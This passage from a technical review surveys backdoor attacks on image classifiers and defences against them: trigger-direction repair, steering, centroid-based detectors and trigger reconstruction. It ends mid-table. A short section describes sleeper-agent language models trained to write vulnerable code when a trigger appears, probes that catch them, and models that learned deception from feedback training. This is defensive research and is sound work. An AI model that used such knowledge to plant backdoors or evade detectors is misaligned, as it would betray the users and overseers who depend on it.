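| Attack | Matched pairs, best layer | FIRE, first image | FIRE, tenth image | ZIP | ShrinkPad |
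|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.7 | 22.6 | 86.2 | 27.2 | 67.4 |
| Blended | 93.0 | 25.4 | 64.0 | 45.0 | 33.8 |
| FTrojan | 93.5 | 29.4 | 67.7 | 61.0 | 78.9 |
| Blind | 76.5 | 3.8 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 26.9 |
| BPP | 85.7 | 29.4 | 78.2 | 63.2 | 75.9 |
| WaNet | 89.7 | 17.6 | 71.4 | 33.6 | 65.6 |
| Input-Aware | 88.1 | 24.6 | 72.1 | 40.2 | 62.4 |

Across all 21 configurations, FIRE's recovered accuracy averaged about 34% on the first image and 70% on the tenth, compared with about 89% for matched pairs at the best layer. The gap was widest for WaNet on traffic signs, where matched pairs gave 96.1% and FIRE reached 42.3% by the tenth image. A suitable direction exists in that network, so FIRE either had not estimated it well by then or stopped at the wrong layer, but the published results do not show which.

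More images did not always help. On traffic signs, recovered accuracy fell between the first and tenth images for BPP, FTrojan and Input-Aware, with the largest drop for Input-Aware, from 71.2% to 61.9%.

FIRE beat ZIP in 9 of the 21 configurations on the first image and in all 21 by the tenth. ZIP treats every image separately, so it cannot improve as the stream grows. ShrinkPad, though simple, was more accurate than FIRE on the first image in 17 configurations. On the tenth image, it was still more accurate against FTrojan on both 18-layer networks, with 78.9% to FIRE's 67.7% on CIFAR-10 and 91.7% to 76.4% on traffic signs. ShrinkPad would therefore usually be the better choice for a system likely to receive only one or two triggered images.

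Both methods are fast enough for live use. On an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor, FIRE took roughly 200 to 250 milliseconds to set up and then 11 to 27 milliseconds per image. ShrinkPad took 3 to 5 milliseconds and ZIP about 1.4 to 1.5 seconds.

All of FIRE's figures assume that a detector has already picked out the triggered images. FIRE does not repair any image that the detector misses. If the detector caught 90% of triggered images and the repair worked on 70% of those, the true label would be restored for only 63% of all triggered images.

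False alarms also affect recovered accuracy, and the effect varies widely between attacks. When a fifth of the flagged images were really clean, recovered accuracy on the tenth image fell by about four percentage points on average. It fell by 12.4 points for WaNet but rose by 5.7 for Blended and 4.3 for FTrojan, and Ahlers and colleagues give no reason for the improvements. FIRE can also mislabel the wrongly flagged images, because it outputs the first label that differs from the network's own. A clean image that the network had classified correctly keeps its label only if no edit changes the network's prediction.

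### Steering vision transformers

Karayalçin and colleagues downloaded backdoored vision transformers with 12 blocks, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). They computed the trigger direction from matched pairs, then added it to clean images and subtracted it from triggered ones, changing either the class token or all the tokens at once.

The table shows their averages for the 33 models with an attack success rate of at least 90%, in percent.

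| Dataset | Models | Clean accuracy | Attack success after adding to class token | Attack success after adding to all tokens | Recovered accuracy after subtracting from class token | Recovered accuracy after subtracting from all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 95.4 | 59.3 | 96.5 | 22.8 | 70.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 78.6 | 62.1 | 87.5 | 19.7 | 39.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 70.7 | 89.0 | 99.5 | 21.6 | 51.9 |
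| All | 33 | 82.8 | 67.6 | 93.7 | 21.3 | 53.8 |

Adding the direction to all tokens worked almost as well as the real trigger, which had an average success rate of 97.7%. Subtracting the direction restored the true label only 53.8% of the time. We would expect this if the displacements share a general direction but differ enough that subtracting their average often fails to return an image to its own class.

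The experiment also puts subtraction at a disadvantage. Karayalçin and colleagues did not tune the strength of the edit. For each model, they reported the layer where the combined score for adding and subtracting rose most from the previous layer. That may not be the layer with the highest score. Removing the direction from the model's weights instead of its activity restored more labels, so the weak steering results do not show that the direction is wrong.

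Changing only the class token worked less well, especially for subtraction. One likely reason is that the other tokens still contain information about the trigger, and later blocks can copy it back into the class token.

The depth at which steering works depends on the kind of trigger. For BadNets, TrojanNN and Blended, which use the same pattern in every image, the all-token edit worked best in the earliest layers. In Blended's Hello Kitty trigger, the ear and the bow fall in different patches and produce different features, but each is always in the same place. A vector with a separate component for every patch can therefore reproduce the whole cartoon before the network has combined its parts. As in the ResNets, this consistency in the early layers comes largely from the pixels.

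Yu found that in an early block of a ResNet-18, the change caused by a BadNets patch was concentrated in a small part of the image, while Blended, SIG and WaNet had already affected nearly all of it.

For Input-Aware, WaNet and BPP, the trigger changes a given patch differently from image to image. Adding one fixed vector to all tokens in the early layers had a lower success rate than the real trigger.

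Editing the class token, by contrast, generally had no effect in the early layers, because information about the trigger had not yet reached it. The attack success rate from adding the direction then rose sharply over two or three layers, and it rose earlier for the subtle triggers WaNet, SSBA and BPP than for the fixed patterns. Karayalçin and colleagues reason that the network can recognise a subtle disturbance from any single patch, but must detect particular features in particular places to recognise a fixed pattern.

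For SSBA, the rise began around the fifth or sixth layer on all three datasets. Karayalçin and colleagues also trained two other vision transformers, DeiT-S and Swin-S, on Tiny ImageNet and saw a similar contrast between BadNets and WaNet.

Recovered accuracy can make the displacements look more consistent than they are. Karayalçin and colleagues note that, in later layers, subtracting the direction might just stop the model from predicting the target class. If the true class had the second-highest score, the model would then predict it even though the representation had not returned to its clean position. This could also inflate the ResNet results after the last block.

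### Moving along the direction in small steps

In the BadNets experiment that raised the average target-class probability from about 7% to nearly 100%, Abad and colleagues used the final hidden representation of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a list of 512 numbers. They measured how far the real trigger moved each clean image in this representation, then moved the image gradually, up to one and a half times that distance, along the same estimated direction they used for every other image.

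The probability stayed close to 100% when Abad and colleagues went beyond the full distance. They take the smooth, S-shaped rise as evidence that the direction matches the trigger's real effect.

The shape itself proves less than it seems to. Only the final linear layer comes after this representation. If u is the shared direction, s the distance the trigger moves a particular image, and α the fraction of that distance travelled, the target class t leads another class c by

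lead(α) = lead(0) + α × s × [w(t) − w(c)] · u

which is a straight line in α. The network turns logits into probabilities with an exponential function, and that turns a steadily growing lead into an S-shaped curve. Any direction that favours the target class over the others would produce one if followed far enough, including a direction towards ordinary images of that class. The more useful finding is that the label flips within the distance the real trigger covers.

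The test also provides little evidence on whether the displacements have equal lengths, because each image moved its own correct distance. Between about 30% and 70% of the way, the target probability varied widely from image to image. Abad and colleagues attribute this to the backdoor affecting some images more strongly than others, although images also differ in how far the target class starts behind the leading class.

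At the full distance along the shared direction, every image had a high target probability, so that direction was good enough to trigger the backdoor. But this was the easier test, and it covered only one network and one attack, which uses a fixed patch.

### How much the displacements vary

All these experiments show what happens when we replace each displacement with the average. To measure the variation directly, we can set v = 0 in the earlier formula for the squared error of a single vector, which gives

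average of ‖d(x)‖² = ‖m‖² + average of ‖d(x) − m‖²

The last term measures the spread around the mean displacement m. Dividing ‖m‖² by the left-hand side gives the share of the movement that the mean accounts for. This share is 100% if all displacements are identical and close to zero if they mostly cancel.

In the earlier example, the displacements (7, −1) and (−1, 7) have a mean of (3, 3), which accounts for only 18/50, or 36%, of the squared movement. Each displacement has a cosine of 0.6 with the mean. A reader given only the mean cannot tell this case from one in which every image moved by (3, 3).

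The studies of subtraction, steering and interpolation do not report this share. Ahlers and colleagues describe the displacements as strongly aligned, but their evidence is recovered accuracy. Abad and colleagues assume that nearly every displacement has at least some minimum cosine with the mean, but do not estimate that minimum. Karayalçin and colleagues publish cosines with the trigger direction, but for adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool the network without the trigger. In language models, *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) compares the average displacements of different triggers. This comparison does not show how much individual prompts vary around each average.

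Yu comes closest to measuring this directly. He took 5,000 matched pairs for each of 12 backdoored ResNet-18 models, covering four attacks with three training runs each, and calculated what he calls spectral diffuseness at the last hidden layer. He gives no formal definition, but it appears to be the share of the movement outside a small set of main directions. It was between 0.009 and 0.017 in 11 of the 12 models, so those directions accounted for almost all of the movement.

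The automatic cut-off appears to have usually kept nine directions, so that does not mean one direction captured almost everything. In one SIG model it kept only one, and the published average for SIG implies a diffuseness of roughly 0.46 in that model. If this reading of the measure is right, the single direction missed nearly half the movement.

There may be nine directions because CIFAR-10 has nine classes besides the target. If the trigger moved images from each of these classes' centroids to one common point, nine directions would be enough to describe all the movement. This would be another case where triggered images share a destination but not a displacement, although Yu did not test this explanation.

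Low diffuseness did not guarantee a successful repair either. When Yu used projection at the same layer, the correlation between diffuseness and the outcome was 0.98 in one set of training runs but 0.28 across all 12 models.

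## Detecting poisoned inputs by their distance from clean centroids

FIRE repairs only images that a separate detector has flagged, so the defender needs a way to detect triggered images. If a trigger moves every image in much the same way, triggered images should form their own group, some distance from ordinary images with the same label. Researchers call this assumption latent separability.

Defenders use distance from class centroids for two tasks. The first is cleaning a training set, which means finding the poisoned images before training a final network on the rest. These images carry the target label, so they contaminate that class's centroid. If they make up a tenth of the class, they shift its mean a tenth of the way from the clean images' mean to their own. The second task is screening a deployed model's inputs as they arrive. The defender can compare each input with centroids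 computed from trusted, clean samples, but usually has to judge it individually.

In a dirty-label attack, the distance between the two groups is not the trigger displacement. Stop signs that the attacker has labelled as speed limits start, on average, from the stop-sign centroid, and the trigger adds its average displacement m. As a group, they therefore differ from real speed-limit signs by

gap = (source-class centroid + m) − target-class centroid

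The gap is the difference that remains between the mean of the triggered images and the mean of the target class. In the earlier two-dimensional example, triggered images of class A have the mean (5, 3) and the target class has the mean (6, 6), so the gap is (−1, −3). Its cosine with the trigger direction, (3, 3), is −0.89, so the two point in nearly opposite directions. A trigger that moved every image exactly to the target-class centroid would leave no gap to detect. In a clean-label attack, the source and target classes are the same, so the gap is m.

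### Activation Clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) described one of the first methods in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. They trained a network on the suspect data and recorded its last hidden layer's activations for every training sample. For each label, they compressed each recording to ten numbers and split the recordings into two clusters with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

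The algorithm always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the defender must still decide whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues tried three tests:

- Retrain the network without one cluster, then see how it classifies the missing images. Clean images mostly get their given label back, while poisoned ones mostly get their source class.
- Compare the clusters' sizes. Clean classes split no more unevenly than 70 to 30, while poison usually formed a cluster about as small as its share of the class.
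- Compute the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. Poisoned classes scored between 0.09 and 0.33, and clean ones between 0.07 and 0.11.

Retraining was the most reliable test but also the slowest. The ranges of silhouette scores for poisoned and clean classes overlap, and one class of traffic signs scored 0.09 with or without poison.

In Chen and colleagues' original experiments, clustering activations correctly sorted 99.97% of handwritten digits when a tenth of each class was poisoned, compared with 58.6% for clustering raw pixels. The method made no mistakes on American traffic signs, or on film reviews in which the trigger was a made-up signature. It also worked when the team merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s.

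Chen and colleagues suggest that clustering works because poisoned images still resemble their source class, which the network must already distinguish from the target class. If so, much of the separation between poisoned and clean images comes from the original content, such as a stop sign, rather than from the trigger, such as a sticker placed on it.

### Spectral Signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, replaced clustering with a score for each image. Their procedure has five steps:

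1. Train a network on the suspect data and collect the representations of all images with one label.
2. Subtract the class mean from each representation.
3. Find the top right singular vector v, the unit vector along which the centred representations vary most.
4. Give each image the score [(h − class mean) · v]².
5. Remove the highest-scoring images, one and a half times as many as the defender thinks the attacker could have poisoned. Do the same for every label, then retrain from scratch.

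Subtracting the mean does no harm here, unlike with matched pairs. The data include both clean and poisoned images, so the difference between the two groups remains as variation around the mean.

Step 5 is wasteful because the defender doesn't know the target class. With ten classes and a limit of 500 poisoned images, the procedure deletes 7,500 images, of which at least 7,000 are clean.

Tran and colleagues proved that the score separates the groups if

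‖gap‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where ε is the poisoned share of the class, less than half, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The smaller the share, the larger the gap has to be:

| Poisoned share of the class | Required squared gap | Required gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600σ² | 24.5σ |
| 5% | 120σ² | 11.0σ |
| 10% | 60σ² | 7.7σ |

This version describes idealised distributions. For a finite sample, the constant 6 becomes 10, which raises the requirement at 5% to about 14σ. Tran and colleagues call their choice of constants somewhat arbitrary.

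The poisoned share ε matters because step 3 finds the direction with the most variance, and mixing the clean and poisoned groups adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)‖gap‖² along the gap. At 5% poison, a gap of 4σ adds 0.76σ², which may be less than the ordinary variation in some other direction, so the singular vector could describe lighting or viewpoint instead. A gap of 11σ adds about 5.7σ², which is more than any ordinary variation.

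Suppose the clean and poisoned images' means are 12σ apart, 5% of the class is poisoned, and v points along the line between the two means. The class mean is then 0.6σ from the clean mean and 11.4σ from the poisoned mean. If both groups have variance σ² along v, the average score is about 1.4σ² for clean images and 131σ² for poisoned ones.

The formal guarantee is looser than this example suggests. It is that some threshold exists with less than a fraction ε of the clean images scoring above it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned images scoring below it. With ε = 0.05, a class of 950 clean and 50 poisoned images could have up to 47 clean images above the threshold, about as many as the poisoned images there.

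The procedure can work well on real networks that don't meet the condition. Tran and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10 with planes labelled as birds, which moved the bird class's mean by 6.2. If 500 of the 5,500 images were poisoned, as in their plots, the gap between the poisoned and clean means is 11 times that, or about 68. Their published singular values imply that the clean birds' largest standard deviation in any direction is about 17, so the gap is only about four standard deviations, half of the eight that the condition requires. The procedure still removed all but 7 of 500 poisoned images. The retrained network classified 1.5% of triggered planes as birds, close to the 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned images.

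In the worst of the main results, the same attack used 250 poisoned images and 57 were not removed, but the retrained network still made the attacker's error only 2% of the time. Scoring raw pixels did not work, so Tran and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, needed the network's representations to make the backdoor stand out.

### SCAn and triggers that work on one class

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) showed in *Demon in the Variant* that an ordinary trigger can dominate a representation. They poisoned a traffic-sign network with 200 triggered images from a single class. The network then gave the target label to 54.6% of triggered images from all classes, and to at least 98.7% of triggered images that showed no sign. This supports the idea of a shared shift, since the trigger's effect carried over to images unlike those in the poisoned data.

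A backdoor can also be source-specific, meaning the trigger works only on images from a chosen class. The representation of a poisoned image then depends on both the trigger and the original content, and the poisoned group overlaps with the clean one.

Tang and colleagues designed SCAn to handle this case by using information from every class. They treat a representation as the sum of a class identity and a variation, such as lighting or pose, and assume that the variation follows the same distribution in all classes. A small set of clean images is enough to estimate its covariance matrix S, which records how much representations vary in each direction and which variations go together. SCAn then measures distance with

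D²(a, b) = (a − b)ᵀ S⁻¹ (a − b)

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to differences in directions where images vary a lot. Suppose clean images have a standard deviation of 4 along one axis and 1 along another, with no correlation between the two. A difference of 4 units along the first axis then adds 1 to the squared distance, and the same difference along the second adds 16.

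For each class, SCAn finds the best division into two groups and calculates

J = sum over the class of [D²(h, class mean) − D²(h, mean of its own group)]

A large J indicates that two groups describe the class much better than one. Two means always fit at least as well as one, so SCAn flags a class only if its J is far above the median for all classes.

For ordinary backdoors on traffic signs, both SCAn and Activation Clustering detected 95% of poisoned classes with no false alarms. For source-specific backdoors, at the same 95% detection rate, SCAn falsely flagged 0.15% of clean classes and Activation Clustering falsely flagged 77.5%.

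SCAn tolerates poison in up to about 17% of each class in its supposedly clean set. Its weaker point is the assumption that images vary in similar ways within every class. This is plausible for faces or traffic signs, but less so for a dataset that contains both dogs and trucks. Tang and colleagues also estimate that, when screening live inputs, SCAn becomes reliable only after about 50 triggered images have arrived.

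### How the early methods hold up

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (Tamang, 2026) tested the two 2018 methods on CIFAR-10 and a set of chest X-rays, with a small white square as the trigger. It measured Spectral Signatures by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

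Tamang ranked the scores within each class before comparing images across classes. This lowers the highest possible AUROC, because if half a class is poisoned, the poisoned images can't all be in its top tenth. The fourth column gives the AUROC that a perfect ranking within the target class would achieve, assuming the clean images in other classes are spread evenly over the ranks.

| Data and share of whole set poisoned | Share of target class poisoned | Spectral Signatures, AUROC | AUROC of a perfect ranking | Poison caught by Activation Clustering |
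|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, 1% | 4% | 0.986 | 0.986 | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 9% | 0.934 | 0.959 | 91.6% |
| X-rays, 5% | 16% | 0.940 | 0.941 | 99.8% |
| X-rays, 10% | 28% | 0.894 | 0.900 | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 0.851 | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0.778 | 0.0% |

Most of the decline in AUROC therefore comes from the ranking. Spectral Signatures did well until poison made up half the target class. Both methods then failed, although the backdoor worked on 97.2% of triggered images. Poisoning a tenth of the data, as Yu did, is common in experiments, and it doubles the size of the target class in a set of ten equal classes.

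Activation Clustering probably failed because Tamang's version flags a cluster only if it contains at most 35% of the class. This rule prevents many false alarms, but it also means the method can't flag a cluster that contains half of the class.

Tamang does not explain the failure of Spectral Signatures, but the squared score could be the cause. When half the class is poisoned, the class mean lies midway between the clean and poisoned groups. In the example with a gap of 12σ, each group is then 6σ from the mean, on opposite sides. Squaring removes the sign that would distinguish them, so both groups have an average score of 37σ².

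False alarms also varied unpredictably between training runs. On clean CIFAR-10 data, Activation Clustering flagged no images in three of five runs and about 3% of all images in the other two.

*BackdoorBench* includes all three early methods, and more recent comparisons usually include some of them alongside a new detector. *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (2023) tests whether a cluster is poisoned by checking if its centroid's features make the network misclassify ordinary images. This resembles adding a trigger direction to clean images. In one set of its experiments, SCAn caught 66.7% of poisoned samples with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, while Beatrix, a later detector that compares correlations between features, caught 99.8% with a false alarm rate of 6.4%.

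*SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the newest of these methods and comes closest to looking for a shared direction. It rebuilds each training image's representation as a weighted average of the representations of 30 trusted images with the same label. It chooses the weights separately for each image, so a dark photograph labelled as a speed limit can be rebuilt mainly from dark speed-limit photographs. It then subtracts the rebuilt representation from the original, looks for a shift that many of the remainders in a class share, and scores each image by how far its remainder lies along that shift.

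Across 12 attacks, SCR caught more than 99.5% of poisoned images on average on each of three datasets, and flagged fewer than 2% of clean ones. Retraining on the cleaned data reduced the average attack success rate to below 1%. SCR caught more poisoned images on average than eight other detectors, including SCAn, Beatrix and SPECTRE. Yang and colleagues gave SPECTRE, an improved form of Spectral Signatures, the target class and the number of poisoned images. The main comparison covers only attacks with a success rate above 80% and assumes a single target class. For dirty-label attacks, the shared shift also includes the difference between source and target classes, so it is not a pure estimate of the trigger direction.

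These methods do not help much when poison has no distinct trigger. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025), Spectral Signatures reached an F1 score of at most 0.34, even with a fifth of the data poisoned. F1 combines the share of poisoned samples caught with the share of flagged samples that are poisoned, and a perfect detector scores 1.

### Comparing an input with trusted centroids, layer by layer

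A defender who receives a finished model may not have its training data, but can still collect a few clean images and compute trusted class centroids from them. In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023) investigated which layer to use. At every layer, they measured the cosine between the target-class centroid and the representation of each image, using triggered images and clean images that the network assigned to the target class.

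Clean images of the target class and triggered images usually differed most in the second half of the network, but not always in the last hidden layer, which most earlier detectors used. The clean images start to align with the class centroid first. Triggered images stay further away until the backdoor takes effect, and by the last layers most of the gap between the two groups may have closed.

Jebreel and colleagues' detector finds a suitable layer from clean images alone:

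1. For each class, compute the centroid at every layer in the second half of the network, and the average cosine between clean images and that centroid.
2. Find the layer where this average rises most from the layer before.
3. For each clean image, add up the cosines at that layer and the two before it. Record the mean and standard deviation of these sums.
4. When the network assigns a new input to the class, compute the same sum and flag the input if it falls more than 2.5 standard deviations below the mean.

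They tested it against six attacks, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and MobileNetV2, a small network, on German traffic signs. The table gives averages over the attacks, in percent. STRIP is a detector that overlays clean images on the input and checks whether the predicted label stays unusually stable.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, triggered inputs caught | CIFAR-10, false alarms | Traffic signs, triggered inputs caught | Traffic signs, false alarms |
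|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | 96.9 | 31.8 | 24.7 | 12.3 |
| SCAn | 79.9 | 1.6 | 45.6 | 6.6 |
| STRIP | 44.4 | 12.3 | 28.9 | 11.1 |
| Layer-wise centroids | 98.1 | 1.3 | 100.0 | 5.9 |

The choice of layer explains much of the difference, and older methods often failed because they used the wrong layer. For BadNets on traffic signs, Jebreel and colleagues' detector caught only 1.3% of triggered inputs when it used the last hidden layer, but almost 100% when it used the layers it had selected. Using the selected layers also raised the share caught by Activation Clustering from 0.3% to 96.3%, and by SCAn from 46.1% to 86.2%.

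The range of useful layers can be narrow. For WaNet on CIFAR-10, the cosine at the eighth of ten layers detected 98.1% of triggered inputs, but the ninth detected 59.8% and the tenth none. The detector's three-layer sum detected 91.0%, less than the eighth layer alone, but using it doesn't require finding the single best layer.

The cosine here compares an image with a centroid, not the trigger direction, and measures both from the origin. It ignores length. In a test on Input-Aware, replacing it with straight-line distance lowered the share of poisoned inputs caught from 99.1% to 53.1% at the same threshold setting.

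### The Mahalanobis gate

Yu's InstantForget, which resets suspicious representations to a neutral mean, begins with a simpler detector. It uses one layer, the last hidden one, and one centroid for all classes together. The score of a representation h is

s(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

where μ is the clean centroid and Σ is the covariance matrix of clean representations, with a small constant added to its diagonal so that the inverse exists. This is the same squared distance that SCAn uses, except that Σ covers differences between classes as well as within them. An input can therefore lie far from μ in a direction that separates ordinary classes without looking suspicious. It gets a high score if it lies in a direction, or a combination of directions, where clean images rarely go.

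Yu estimated μ and Σ from 2,000 clean images. He then scored a separate set of clean images and set the threshold at their 90th percentile, so that about 10% of clean inputs would exceed it. The error in this false-alarm rate has a known limit. With n images in the separate set, the true rate is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no higher than

10% + √[ln(2/δ) / 2n]

For 2,000 images and a probability of 95%, this gives about 13%. The limit applies only to false alarms and doesn't guarantee that triggered inputs will score highly.

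On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the gate's AUROC averaged 0.981 over BadNets, Blended, SIG and WaNet, compared with 0.840 for SCALE-UP and 0.534 for STRIP. SCALE-UP checks whether the prediction stays the same when the pixel values are scaled up. At the chosen threshold, the gate caught 92.6% of triggered inputs and flagged 9.5% of clean ones.

Detection was weakest on WaNet, with an AUROC of 0.932 and 72.2% of triggered inputs caught, compared with an average of about 99% for the other three attacks. Jebreel and colleagues' results suggest that an earlier layer might work better for WaNet, but Yu used the same layer throughout.

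How well the gate works also depends on the network. Yu repeated the test on eight architectures with the same settings, and the results were good on six. On EfficientNet-B0, the gate caught 27.2% of triggered inputs. On VGG16-BN, it caught 10.1%, about the same as its false-alarm rate and so no better than random flagging. The gate failed on both networks against all four attacks, which suggests the cause is the shape of their latent spaces rather than one unusual trigger.

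Results in other domains were similarly uneven. The gate detected at least 98% of triggered brain scans and chest X-rays. It detected every 3D shape with a small patch of added points, but only 17.1% of shapes whose trigger was spread over the whole object.

Even where detection works well, a 10% false-alarm rate is a problem if triggers are rare. If 1% of inputs carry the trigger, only about 9% of flagged inputs are triggered at the average rates on CIFAR-10. FIRE would then build its poisoned centroid mostly from clean images. In Ahlers and colleagues' test of FIRE, only a fifth of the flagged inputs were clean. To match that at the CIFAR-10 rates, about 29% of all inputs would have to carry the trigger. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more triggered inputs.

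Attacks trained to remove latent separability can defeat such detectors, including Yu's and those of Jebreel and colleagues. Wu and colleagues say this is typical of backdoor research, where new attacks soon break the assumption behind each new defence.

### Probes for sleeper agents

Research on language models provides another way to find a direction without the trigger. Sleeper agents are models that researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained to behave normally until a prompt contained a trigger, and then to write vulnerable code or insult the user. In 2024, Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* introduced a detector for these models that needed neither triggered prompts nor knowledge of the bad behaviour.

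The researchers gave a model a short exchange in which a person asks the model whether it is doing something dangerous and the model answers yes, then the same exchange with the answer no. They subtracted the model's activations in the second case from those in the first to get a direction in the residual stream. To score a new prompt, they measured how far the model's activations lay along this direction just before it began to respond.

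The scores separated prompts that would set off the bad behaviour from those that would not, with an AUROC above 99%. Similar probes worked well across several base models, triggers, training methods and types of bad behaviour. Anthropic attributes this to the models' strong linear representation of whether a prompt will set off the behaviour.

This is evidence for separability, but not for a consistent trigger displacement. The exchanges contain no trigger, so the direction cannot be the average shift that a particular trigger causes. It may reflect what the model is about to do, which would explain why the same exchanges worked for different triggers.

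Anthropic presented the work as early-stage research and left open whether the result would hold for models not deliberately trained as sleeper agents. *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* later found that probes of this kind did not generalise to unintended deception, in models that had become better at persuading people of wrong answers as a side effect of training on human feedback. Those models had no planted trigger, so the finding casts more doubt on using such probes as general lie detectors than on using them against backdoors.

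## Finding the target class when the trigger is unknown

Someone who downloads a trained network usually has no triggered images and doesn't know which class an attacker would have chosen. They have the weights and perhaps a few clean images, so they can treat each class in turn as the suspected target and measure the smallest change that makes the network assign clean images to it. A backdoor is a shortcut into one class, so moving images into that class should take an unusually small change.

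Neural Cleanse, a detector from 2019, runs this test on pixels. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the network classify clean images as that class, then flags any class whose patch is much smaller than the others. This works for sticker-like triggers, but no fixed patch can reproduce WaNet's warp or the different trigger that Input-Aware generates for each image.

### Searching for the trigger in feature space

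Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, moved the search into the network's representations. They reasoned that a trigger works whatever else the image shows, so the activity that represents it should be independent of the rest. In their account, triggered images have nearly the same values on a small set of neurons, while the other neurons vary freely. They call this set of points a hyperplane:

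H = {a : m ⊙ a = m ⊙ t}

Here a is a representation, m is a mask that selects the neurons, t holds their fixed values, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry.

The claim is about where triggered images end up. They need not all move by the same amount to get there, as in the last layers of the ResNets. They would do so only if the selected neurons barely varied on clean images, for example because these neurons are inactive until the trigger appears.

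As evidence, Wang and colleagues plotted the overall size of the activity in the 3% of neurons that mattered most to each backdoor, using six backdoored ResNet-18 models. This size was similar for most triggered images. That supports a weaker claim than the formula, because two images can have the same overall activity with different values on each neuron.

The detector FeatureRE trains a small image-editing network for each suspected target class. The network learns slight edits that give clean images nearly the same values on a set of at most 5% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer. FeatureRE then copies the average of those values into the representations of unedited images, leaving the other neurons unchanged. If the model then assigns more than 80% of the images to the suspected class, FeatureRE flags it.

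With ten clean images per class, FeatureRE detected 92 of 100 backdoored models in the main comparison. Its advantage was greatest for triggers that vary between images. It detected 19 of 20 Input-Aware models, while four detectors that search for a pixel pattern each detected between two and four. The same four each detected at least 18 of 20 BadNets models.

To remove a backdoor, Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the selected neurons' activity. This cut the average attack success rate from 96.8% to 0.3% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged, but they did not report recovered accuracy. They also tested FeatureRE against an attack designed to reduce the separation between trigger features and ordinary ones. Its detection accuracy fell to 65%, from 98% against ordinary BadNets, although the attack also lowered the network's clean accuracy from 94.3% to 87.4%.

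Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *BAN* that FeatureRE and its successors rely too heavily on backdoor features being clearly distinct from ordinary ones, which is not always the case with simple pixel triggers. They use the example of BTI-DBF, a later method that learns a mask to separate ordinary features from backdoor features. Its objective doesn't limit the mask's size, so the mask can grow to cover every feature and leave none to examine for a backdoor. BTI-DBF could therefore miss BadNets backdoors, and adding a penalty on the mask's size fixed the problem. The criticism applies less clearly to FeatureRE, which detected all 20 BadNets models in Wang and colleagues' own test.

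Xu and colleagues also perturb the network's weights so that it makes more mistakes on clean images. In a backdoored network, most of these mistakes assign images to the target class. Combining the weight perturbation with a feature mask raised the average detection rate by about 10% over BTI-DBF.

### The shortest shift into each class

A simpler approach needs no image-editing network. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) work only with the last hidden representation, where the rest of the network is linear. For each class k, they find the shortest single vector s that moves every clean image into that class:

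minimise ½‖s‖² subject to [w(k) − w(j)] · [h(x) + s] ≥ 0

For every clean image x, class k's logit after the shift must be at least as high as the logit of every other class j. The published formula leaves out the constants b(c) that the classifier adds to each logit.

On CIFAR-10, Iwahana and colleagues used 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images. With nine rival classes, that makes 22,500 conditions. However, if s is long enough for the image in which class j leads class k by the most, it is long enough for all the others. Only nine conditions remain:

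[w(k) − w(j)] · s ≥ M(j)

where M(j) is the largest lead that class j has over class k in any of the images. A standard solver can find the exact answer, which always has the form

s = sum over j of λ(j) × [w(k) − w(j)], with every λ(j) at least zero

The vector s is therefore a mixture of the classifier's weights, so it necessarily overlaps with whatever the network uses to recognise class k. With ten classes, s can vary in only nine of the 512 dimensions of a ResNet-18's last hidden layer. If the real trigger also moves images in directions that the last layer ignores, s cannot capture that movement. A single extreme image can determine the length of s, because each condition depends on one worst case.

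Iwahana and colleagues treat the target class's vector as a reconstruction of the average trigger displacement. They reason that attackers keep triggers small, so the displacement should be close to the smallest that changes the label. The argument is loose because a faint trigger can have a large internal effect, and the BadNets trigger that Abad and colleagues studied moved most images further than necessary. Even so, Iwahana and colleagues found that the vector and the actual displacement were strongly correlated across neurons on CIFAR-10.

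### Testing for an unusually short vector

To find the target class, Iwahana and colleagues compare the lengths of the vectors:

z(k) = (length of class k's vector − mean length) / standard deviation of the lengths

They flag a class if its z falls below a threshold, which was −2.0 for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. The next table applies that threshold to three invented ten-class networks.

| Invented network | Lengths of the ten vectors | Mean | Standard deviation | Lowest z | Result |
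|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One backdoored class | 4, 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12 | 9.4 | 2.11 | −2.56 | Flagged |
| No backdoor | 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12 | 10.0 | 1.10 | −1.83 | Not flagged |
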